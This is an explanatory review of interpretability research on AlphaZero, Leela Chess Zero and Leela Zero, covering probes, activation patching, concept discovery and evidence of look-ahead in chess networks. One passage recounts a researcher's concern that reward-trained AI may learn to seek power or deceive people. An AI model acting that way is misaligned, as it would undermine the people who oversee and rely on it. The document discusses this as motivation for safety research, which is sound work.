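# Interpreting AlphaZero-style game-playing networks: AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Leela Zero

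## The networks, the open problem and the tools

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced it in December 2017. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and reached superhuman strength in all three games within 24 hours. It lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. Two separate open-source projects use the same approach. Leela Chess Zero recreates AlphaZero for chess, and Leela Zero recreates AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which AlphaZero generalised.

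Each program is built around a neural network with tens of millions of adjustable numbers or more. Training determined their values, and nobody wrote down what they encode. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out by tracing which computations inside a trained network produce its output.

### How the networks learn

The network takes a board position as input and has two output stages, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head predicts the result of the game as a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). Running the network once on one position is called a forward pass.

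The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which tries out lines of play from the current position. Each trial, or simulation, walks down a tree of positions and at every step follows the move with the highest score. In Leela Chess Zero, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe it in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the score of a move is

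Q + c · P · √(visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability from the policy head, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through it, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours rarely tried moves with a high P. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search passes the value back up the path, flipping the sign at each move because one player's gain is the other's loss.

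AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games. The share of visits that each move received at the top of the tree forms a new set of probabilities, π, and the program drew its move from these. When the game ended, the result z was known too. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted value v towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy's probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π, and the third, scaled by a constant c, discourages large parameters. The improved network then played the next games, its searches supplied better targets, and the cycle repeated over 44 million games of chess.

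Suppose the policy head gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it forces checkmate. The search then directs more and more simulations through the sacrifice. If the move ends up with 700 of the 800 visits, training pushes its probability from 5% towards 87.5%. The network is thus trained to produce in one forward pass an answer that took the search hundreds of evaluations.

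The central question is whether a network under this pressure learns to search internally, working out future moves between input and output, or learns a very large stock of heuristics that usually agree with the search. Either could reduce the loss. Strong play doesn't settle the question, but it does make it a serious one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) puts the rating of one Leela policy network, playing without search, above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

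One of their puzzles illustrates the difficulty. White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by playing a rook to h4. A player who finds the knight move has probably already seen the rook move. But a reader replying to Erik Jenner's post of the same title pointed out that the network may instead have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king stands on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Recognizing this pattern, which spans several moves, would give the same answer.

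Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from learned search, two ideas that are easy to confuse. Look-ahead means using information about future moves along a line of play to choose the current move. Learned search means comparing several such lines inside the network, which is more demanding and harder to show.

### The networks

Four networks supply most of the evidence.

| Network | Game | Structure | Open to outsiders? |
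|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess | 20 convolutional layers, 8×8×256 activations after each | Analyses and datasets only |
| Leela Chess Zero T82 | Chess | 15 transformer layers, 768 activations per square, 24 attention heads per layer, about 109 million parameters | Yes |
| Leela Chess Zero BT4 | Chess | 15 transformer layers, 1,024 activations per square, 32 attention heads per layer | Yes |
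| Leela Zero | Go | 40 convolutional blocks, 256 channels, about 47 million parameters | Yes |

Activations are the numbers a network computes at its intermediate layers for a given input. In the AlphaZero network that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), every layer has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total. A convolution computes a square's new activations from those of the square and its immediate neighbours. Each layer then adds its result to the previous activations, so information can pass through many layers largely unchanged. McGrath and colleagues also had copies of the network saved at regular points in training, so they could study when a concept appeared as well as where in the network it appeared.

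Convolutions suit Go, where stones act mainly on adjacent points. In chess a bishop can act across the whole board at once, and a convolutional network needs several layers to carry information that far. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, give this as the reason for moving to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer's attention heads let any square draw information from any other within a single layer. Leela's transformers process each square the way a language model processes a word. A researcher can therefore look at the activations on h4, or at how strongly g6 draws on h4, and expect them to relate to those squares.

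T82's policy head strengthens that expectation because it scores each move using only the final activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

T82's developers trained it on search results from an earlier model rather than on its own games. Jenner and colleagues regard this as similar to AlphaZero's training objective, because AlphaZero's policy also learns to match the output of a search. The original T82 takes the current position and the seven before it as input. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to use only the current position, so that they could alter a piece without inventing a game history to match. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the retrained version, whereas Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original. Sandmann and colleagues put T82's size at roughly 95 million parameters,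 while Jenner and Cruz give 109 million.

BT4 is newer and stronger than T82. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to break the whole of BT4 into interpretable parts. Most of the evidence for look-ahead comes from T82. Both networks are called Leela, but a mechanism found in one may not exist in the same form in the other.

### Nanda's four problems

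Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who works mainly on language models, set out the challenge in *200 COP in MI*, part of a series called "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability". The instalment on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, appeared between 28 December 2022, when the series opened, and 12 February 2023, when another post already linked to it. Nanda graded difficulty from A to D, with D the hardest. Four of the problems concern AlphaZero-style networks:

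- Problem 8.1 (B to C): replicate some of the AlphaZero work by McGrath and colleagues on Leela Chess Zero. Nanda would start with non-negative matrix factorisation, a way of breaking a layer's activations into a few recurring patterns, and try to interpret those.
- Problem 8.2 (C to D): try the same on an open-source AlphaZero-style Go program, and see whether it gets any traction.
- Problem 8.3 (C to D): train a small AlphaZero on a simple game such as tic-tac-toe and apply the work there. Nanda warns that even the training will be hard.
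- Problem 8.4 (D): extend the work on "LeelaZero" and find anything about how a feature is computed, starting near the beginning or end of the network. A feature here is a property of the position that the activations encode.

Leela Zero is the Go program, but problem 8.4 follows on from 8.1 and presumably means the chess network. The difficulty rating rises from B to D between those two problems. Finding how a network's layers compute king safety from the placement of the pieces is much harder than finding that the network represents king safety.

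Nanda wrote that his expertise was in language models and that these were "fairly uninformed takes" that probably missed relevant earlier work. He called the ratings rough and expected a problem rated B in this instalment to be harder than one rated B elsewhere in the series. In July 2024 he added that the series had become fairly out of date.

Nanda became interested in AlphaZero because McGrath and colleagues had found that it learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. He wanted to know how far agents trained by reinforcement learning model their environment, rather than relying on a big bundle of heuristics, and whether they reason explicitly about their future actions. His underlying concern was safety. He thought it fairly likely that human-level AI would involve a good deal of reinforcement learning, and that training a system to find creative ways of earning reward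 was especially likely to produce dangerous behaviour, such as seeking power or deceiving people. Much of the work on that danger seemed speculative to him, and he hoped that looking for goals and plans inside real systems would give it some grounding.

Jenner, who led the work on look-ahead, calls its results "only mildly useful for AI safety" in his post. He knows of no compelling safety use for a vague, high-level picture of a network's algorithm, and suspects that probes or similar methods would find the safety-relevant parts more easily. He also doubts that Leela contains the kind of search that safety researchers worry about, which has a compact, explicit objective that could in principle be replaced without changing the rest of the search. Leela might instead compare lines of play using chess-specific rules of thumb, without ever representing the aim of winning.

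This counts against one of Nanda's hopes more than the others. If Jenner is right, a chess network is a poor place to look for an explicit goal. Researchers can still use one to study whether planning arises in a network that nobody designed to plan, and whether anyone can reverse-engineer that planning. These networks also differ from the ones Nanda cared most about. He was mainly interested in policy-gradient methods, which developers use on language models and which make actions more or less likely according to the reward that follows. AlphaZero's policy learns to imitate a search instead, so lessons about how it came to plan may not carry over.

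### The tools

Jenner had expected to need new techniques but found that established ones were mostly sufficient when applied in quite specific ways. Five of these established techniques recur in research on these networks, and the puzzle with the knight on g6 can illustrate them all.

A linear probe is a simple regression that predicts a quantity of interest from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted w·z + b, where z is the list of activations at one layer, to concepts such as whether a player has both bishops. For the puzzle, one might train a probe on many positions to predict whether a rook will give mate on its next move. If the probe does well on positions it was not fitted to, the information is present in an easily readable form, though later layers may not use it. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They also fitted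 the same regressions to the raw input and to random targets, to check how much of a probe's success came from the network.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher makes a corrupted copy of the puzzle, perhaps by adding a piece that prevents the mate, and runs the network on both boards. The researcher then runs the original board again, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the output depended on something stored at that square and layer. Researchers usually measure the change in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where a drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%. The evidence is causal, but it covers only what differs between the two boards, so the result depends heavily on how the researcher corrupts the puzzle.

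Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting it to zero. Each attention head in T82 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and a researcher can delete just the one that carries information from h4 to g6. If the knight move then loses its probability, that connection mattered. Ablation is causal evidence too, but a damaged network may play badly for reasons unrelated to the component's normal function. Deleting other connections for comparison guards against this.

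Steering replaces the activations h with h + αd, where d is a chosen direction and α is the strength. Sandmann and colleagues use directions tied to concepts such as king safety. In the puzzle, one could steer the network to give king safety less weight and see whether the knight sacrifice becomes more likely. Lin and colleagues use directions that each represent one feature, and they set α = −1 to subtract it, which amounts to ablating the feature. Steering shows that a direction can change the move, but it is weaker evidence that the direction explains the network's ordinary choices. A fair test compares the direction with random directions of the same size.

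The logit lens feeds intermediate activations directly to the output head, skipping the remaining layers. Applying the policy head after layer 9 gives a complete set of move probabilities for that depth, and repeating this at every layer shows where the knight move becomes the top choice or loses probability. This is awkward in Leela because the network rescales its activations after each attention and feed-forward step, so Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the later layers' contributions but kept their rescaling. The lens can show that a move leads at layer 9 and has negligible probability at the output, but only an intervention such as patching or steering can show what suppressed it.

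## Which concepts the chess networks represent and how they compute them

Before asking how AlphaZero chooses a move, McGrath and colleagues asked whether its activations contain anything a chess player would recognise. If they didn't, the network would probably stay opaque even under close study. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik co-authored the study, and its final version appeared in 2022.

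### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In this work, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. Some concepts, such as having both bishops, are either 1 or 0. Others, such as mobility, which compares how freely each side's pieces can move, take a range of values. Chess programmers had already written many such functions, so McGrath and colleagues took the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, including material, king safety, threats and space. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

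They trained AlphaZero for a million steps and fitted a separate linear probe for each concept, at each layer, in copies of the network saved along the way. The probe minimises

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁

where zₙ is the layer's activations on position n and cₙ is the value of the concept there. The first term is the average squared error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. A layer has 16,384 activations and a probe had at most 100,000 training positions, so an unrestrained regression could easily have fitted coincidences. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe squeezes w·z + b into a probability.

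All the positions came from human games and stayed the same throughout, so a change in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network. The score is r² on 30,000 positions the probe had not seen, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Yes-or-no concepts have a similar scale, on which coin-flipping scores 0.

A network can only make the information in its input easier to read, not add to it, so its contribution is how much better a probe does on the network's activations than the same kind of probe does on the raw board. Probes for random targets scored zero everywhere. As a further check, probes were also fitted to the earliest saved copy of the network, which has random weights, and many concepts scored low there too.

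McGrath and colleagues could predict many concepts well from the trained network's activations. They could predict Stockfish's total evaluation with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. Accuracy for "the player is in check" and "the player can capture the queen" rose over the early layers, while accuracy for "the opponent threatens mate in one" kept rising through the whole network. They take this last result as a sign that the network looks one move ahead, since the concept depends on what the opponent could do next.

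Probes predicted some other concepts poorly at every layer, including the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. For a few concepts, scores stayed near zero throughout the network. Many of the poorly predicted concepts involve pawns. The method may be partly responsible, because a probe that can use only a few activations can't easily capture a concept spread over many squares.

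Linear probe scores for threats, material and imbalance (Stockfish's adjustment for the mix of pieces each side has) peaked early in the network and then fell. Later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the layer-10 probe for Stockfish's total evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network benefits from accounting for the recapture. The probe's errors seem to reflect this difference.

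### The order of learning

Most of these concepts were barely readable until about 32,000 training steps, after which the scores rose quickly. To see which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from the concept values c, using tanh(w·c + b), and tracked the weights w through training. The weights for material and space were distinguishable from zero by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became distinguishable only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000. In a separate regression on piece counts alone, the relative values of the pieces approached chess textbook values after 128,000 steps.

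Opening play changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy head spread its probability almost evenly over the 20 possible first moves. The probability then concentrated on 1. e4 within about 10,000 steps. Before seeing these results, Kramnik compared games between successive copies and described a similar order of learning. The 16,000-step copy misjudged material and lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step copy. He thought the main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps was in king safety.

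AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, whereas those of human players have become more varied over the centuries. The entropy of AlphaZero's first move, a measure of how widely its choices are spread, fell from 4.32 bits, the value for 20 equally likely moves, to an average of 2.86. In recorded human games, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone played 1. e4, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is loose because the human records come from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include games from early in training, when it played weakly.

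AlphaZero's opening preferences sometimes differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four training runs gave around 90% of the probability to one reply, and the other two gave more than 85% to the other.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

Probes find imbalance in the early layers, but it contributes almost nothing to predicting the value head's output, so the network may not use it. A probe may also detect something that is correlated with a concept rather than the concept itself. The usual remedy is to change the concept and see how the output changes, but McGrath and colleagues point out that chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. If a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Editing the activations directly avoids this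 problem, but may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

The other limitation is that a probe can find only concepts that someone has coded. For most of these concepts, the probe's score levelled off about halfway through AlphaZero's 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that their list mostly covers the earlier layers. The later layers' computations remained largely unknown.

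McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to find concepts without a predefined list, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which Nanda later suggested for Leela. At each layer, they approximated the 256 activations on every square as a sum of 36 recurring patterns, each with a weight of zero or more, and drew the weights on the board. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third layer marked the opponent's full diagonals. This increase in range is what one would expect of a convolutional network. Another third-layer pattern showed how many enemy pieces could reach each square. One in layer 18 seemed to mark good squares to move to, but the researchers could not explain most of the patterns in the late layers.

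Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested whether a network that plays the board game Hex uses concepts as well as whether it represents them. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their own two edges wins. One basic concept is the bridge, a pair of a player's stones that can be linked through either of two empty cells, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other. The researchers fitted probes for nine such concepts and, to test use, built boards on which a player must use a given concept to win.

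By the end of training, the Hex agent used all the concepts that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, where a stone can't affect the result, and still filled them in 25% of the tests. That may be harmless, since a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game already won. The agent's play also improved before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later, as expected of a network trained to imitate its search.

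These tests still don't show that the agent's representation of a concept affects its play. Lovering and colleagues didn't alter the representation of a bridge to see whether the agent then misplayed one, and they concede that an agent could pass every test simply by blocking a chain that is about to win. For Nanda's problem 8.3, on small AlphaZeros in simple games, the study is encouraging because all its experiments took only about 24 hours of GPU time. Networks of two and four layers also showed the same pattern, with concepts that win at once clearest in late layers and longer-term ones clearest in the middle. But the study used agents that another researcher had already trained, so it avoided training, the step Nanda expected to be hard.

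### Concepts nobody had labelled

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people might not have. Instead of human labels they used AlphaZero's search. In a given position the search prefers one line of play and rejects others, and they assumed that some concept explains the preference. They then looked for the smallest vector v that satisfies

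v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected line. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. "Smallest" again means the lowest sum of absolute weights. Each vector had to satisfy the inequality against several rejected lines, branching off at different points, which makes an accidental solution less likely.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the same work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) checked a version of the method on concepts with known labels. In the last layer before the output heads, the inequalities held on 99% of fresh examples for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a standard suite of strategic positions and 76% for Stockfish's evaluation terms. Amplifying a concept's vector also moved AlphaZero's play towards that concept, which is some evidence that the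 network uses it.

Most of the vectors found without labels were of little interest, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the concepts.

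The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector better than the human ones did, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. A concept that passes is unusual relative to the way AlphaZero's network represents a sample of human games, but it could still be familiar to a grandmaster.

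Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and attempted new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
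| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour helps because the pawn push weakens Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with results so spread out, the standard error across 13 concepts can't be much below 0.3. The gain is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The experiment with a network student included a control trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random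 AlphaZero positions for comparison. As Schut and colleagues note, looking at a dozen strange solutions might prompt a strong player to consider strange moves in general. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that elite players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's choices after studying a few examples, but not that they learned these particular concepts or would win more games with them.

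### Breaking BT4 into features

Finding a concept in a network doesn't show how the network computes it, and working that out is Nanda's problem 8.4. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to sparse methods, which describe activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. In 2024 Poupart applied one of these methods, contrastive sparse autoencoders, to Leela Chess Zero and analysed which features were associated with good and bad lines of play.

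Lin and colleagues went further and decomposed the computations of BT4 as well as its activations. Besides attention, each BT4 layer has a feed-forward part called an MLP, which processes each square separately. For every part they trained a sparse replacement layer that takes the same input and tries to reproduce the same output. The replacement for an MLP computes

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D z + b_D

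It scores 16,384 candidate features on each square, keeps the 30 strongest and sets the rest to zero, then rebuilds the output from those 30. The replacement for attention works similarly, except that each feature carries a single number from some squares to another, so a feature's activation on h7 can be traced to the squares it came from. The replacements are approximate. They account for more than 60% of the variance in the output of every part they replace, but are less accurate for attention in the middle layers.

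Three chess players, the strongest rated above 2100, scored each feature from 1 to 5 on how consistently it responded to one thing. MLP features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for BT4's original neurons. Lin and colleagues also wrote and tested explicit rules for when some features are active. In the table below, precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds.

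| Feature marks | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square the player's bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The target square of the network's top move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |

The low recall for mate threats may mean that several narrower features each detect only some of them. Lin and colleagues list about 20 tested features out of more than 490,000 in the replacement layers, so the table shows that some features are clear, but not that most are.

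### A missed mate in one

To trace a decision, Lin and colleagues subtract one active feature at a time from BT4's activations and record how the probability of a chosen move changes. They keep the most influential features, then subtract the earlier ones again to see which later ones depend on them. They call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway.

The main example is a position that BT4 gets wrong. White can mate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending h7. BT4 gives the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. Such failures are rare, and BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

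Much of the pathway makes sense in chess terms. Three attention features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the probability of the mate to 23.4%, a modest effect. Subtracting twice the strength of these features lowered it to 0.7%, but this goes beyond removing the bishop information and may produce activations that never occur in normal play, so 23.4% is the better guide. Another feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends. It was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied it to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

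White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, caused the mistake. Without the pawn, BT4 gave the mate a probability of 91.7%. With the pawn on the board but its "own pawn" feature on g2 removed, the probability was 90.6%. Because the two probabilities are so close, the pawn must influence the choice mainly through this feature.

Lin and colleagues attribute the influence to excessive attention to defence. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and removing its feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. They suggest that BT4 represents the queen as safe and the position as solid, and so does not prioritise immediate action. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for removing the pawn feature. A second test, which made g7 look exposed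 to a rook check, lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by about 3 points. Most of the path from the pawn to the blunder is still unexplained.

### Separate pathways and learned search

Lin and colleagues then asked whether BT4 uses the same features for different candidate moves. They listed the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves in a position, then divided the number of features in both lists by the number of distinct features across the two lists. The overlap averaged 7.05%, or roughly 13 shared features out of 100, compared with an expected 0.17% for randomly chosen features. The average was 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

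They describe this as parallel reasoning. BT4's policy head, like T82's, scores a move from its starting and target squares, so two moves on different squares will draw on mostly different features even if the network only matches each one against familiar patterns. The separate features therefore don't show learned search, in which the network would follow two lines of play side by side and choose the better one. The higher overlap for moves that share a starting square fits the simpler pattern-matching account.

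Learned search would need features that represent how each line turns out, and a step where the prospects of one line affect the score of another. The measurements show little such interaction. In positions with a clear favourite move, removing a feature changed later features on the same move's pathway by 67.1% on average, but those on the other move's pathway by 1.8%. The network could still compare lines in less influential features that the analysis left out.

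The evidence for look-ahead along a single line is stronger. Lin and colleagues also traced a knight sacrifice on g6 that prepares a rook mate on h4, the combination in Jenner and colleagues' puzzle. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, although no rook stood there yet, and an attention feature in layer 14 carried that information to g6, where BT4 was about to play its knight.

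## How Leela Chess Zero looks ahead, and why it sometimes drops the right move

Jenner and colleagues were the first to present evidence of look-ahead in Leela. They ran T82 without search, so any planning they found had to happen within one forward pass. They count each player's turn as a move. In their example, the first move is a knight sacrifice on g6, the second is Black's capture, and the third is the rook mate on h4.

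If T82 uses look-ahead, it must hold information about the rook move while it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be stored on the rook move's squares, because T82's policy head scores each move from the activations on the squares where it starts and ends. They could then test for look-ahead by checking whether the choice of the knight move depends on the activations on h4, one of the rook move's squares.

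### Choosing the positions

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. Many such puzzles can be solved with a simple rule of thumb, so a correct answer is weak evidence of look-ahead. To remove the easy ones, they used Little Demon 2, a Leela network with only 390,000 parameters, and discarded any puzzle in which it gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which kept the lines forcing. T82 had to give each of the player's correct moves at least 50%, because when a network fails a puzzle, researchers don't know which of the many wrong lines to look for inside it. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all these conditions.

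The filter disproportionately keeps puzzles with sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, as in the example, compared with 47% in the original set.

Activation patching also needs a corrupted version of each position. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept those that reduced T82's probability for the original best move to below 10% but lowered the small network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. Of these, they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. The corruption therefore matters for a reason that the stronger T82 detects and the small network misses.

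### Three lines of evidence

The first experiment patched one square in one layer at a time. In the example, the corrupted board differs from the original on h6, and patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers. Patching h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and patching g6 has the largest effect in the late layers because the policy head reads the knight move there.

The same pattern holds across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. Excluding the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect of any square in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The opponent's move had no comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why.

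Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if the network carries it to g6. One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that brings information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

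Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they took the heads for the piece making that move and blocked the information leaving its target square. They left open the connection to the square the piece comes from, so that T82 could still represent the move but not its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square in the right heads, had little effect.

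The third experiment tried to read the future move directly. Given the first move's target square t₁, a bilinear probe scores every square y as

(U·h_y) · (V·h_t₁) + c

where h_y and h_t₁ are the activations on the two squares, and U, V and c are learned. The form copies the way an attention head decides how strongly one square should draw on another. The highest-scoring square was the third move's target in 92% of puzzles after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

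These results make a good case for look-ahead in this set of puzzles. The probe can recover the future move, and the interventions show that T82's choice depends on the square where that move is stored. The case is weaker when the first two moves land on different squares, because most effects shrink and zeroing L12H12's other weights has a larger effect than zeroing the weight from the third move to the first.

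A fall in log odds also doesn't measure how often the network would have played a different move. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026), for example, reports that patching another chess transformer along a direction for pinned pieces often changed its value prediction but rarely its recommended move. Patching along a control direction for a broader concept had a larger effect.

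Jenner and colleagues list four limitations. They don't describe precisely how T82 implements look-ahead. They study a single line of play and don't test whether T82 compares several. The chess positions they use are unusually complex, and chess may favour look-ahead more than other domains do. In the discussion under his post, Jenner added that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, though he had only informal observations of this.

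### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz addressed the second limitation and also asked how far ahead the information reaches. The study sorts puzzles by the squares the moves land on, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, the moves land on three different squares.

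The effects of patching differ between these groups of puzzles. Patching L12H12 lowers the log odds by 0.73 in the 112 group, more than any other head does in any three-move group. No head has a strong effect in the 122 and 123 groups. In five-move lines, patching the fifth move's target has a clear effect in the 11223 group and hardly any in the 11233 group. L12H12 also has a larger effect in lines that lead to mate, while L12H17 has a larger effect in lines that don't.

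A future move matters most when the opponent has just captured on the player's last target square and the player then moves elsewhere. This pattern holds for the third and fifth moves, but only partly for the seventh. L12H12 carries information back from both the third and fifth moves. T82 therefore seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms at different distances into the future.

Cruz concludes that T82 can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence at that distance is thin. In about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, patching the last target square had a small effect that varied between groups of puzzles. Cruz probed for that square in one group, and the probe located it only slightly better than a probe on an untrained network did.

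To study alternative lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which T82 gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and gives high probability to the moves that follow in both lines. The lines had to be three moves long, avoid checkmate and use different squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified, and the four groups with reported patching results contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

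Corrupting the third move's target in the line that starts with move B often raised the odds of the other first move, A, and vice versa. T82 thus holds information about the later moves of both lines. But the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so lowering B's score automatically raises A's probability. The result would look the same if T82 scored each line separately and never compared them before the output. L12H12's behaviour fits this reading, since it carried information back along each line with little crossing between them. Some crossing appeared in positions that Cruz composed by hand, in which two first moves lead to mate.

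### Does this amount to learned search?

p.b., the LessWrong reader who suggested that Leela might simply recognise the pattern behind the knight move, then tested the idea in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). If Leela picks the first move of a combination because it has found the mate, its value head should predict a win, whereas the prediction may remain uncertain if Leela has only recognised a promising pattern.

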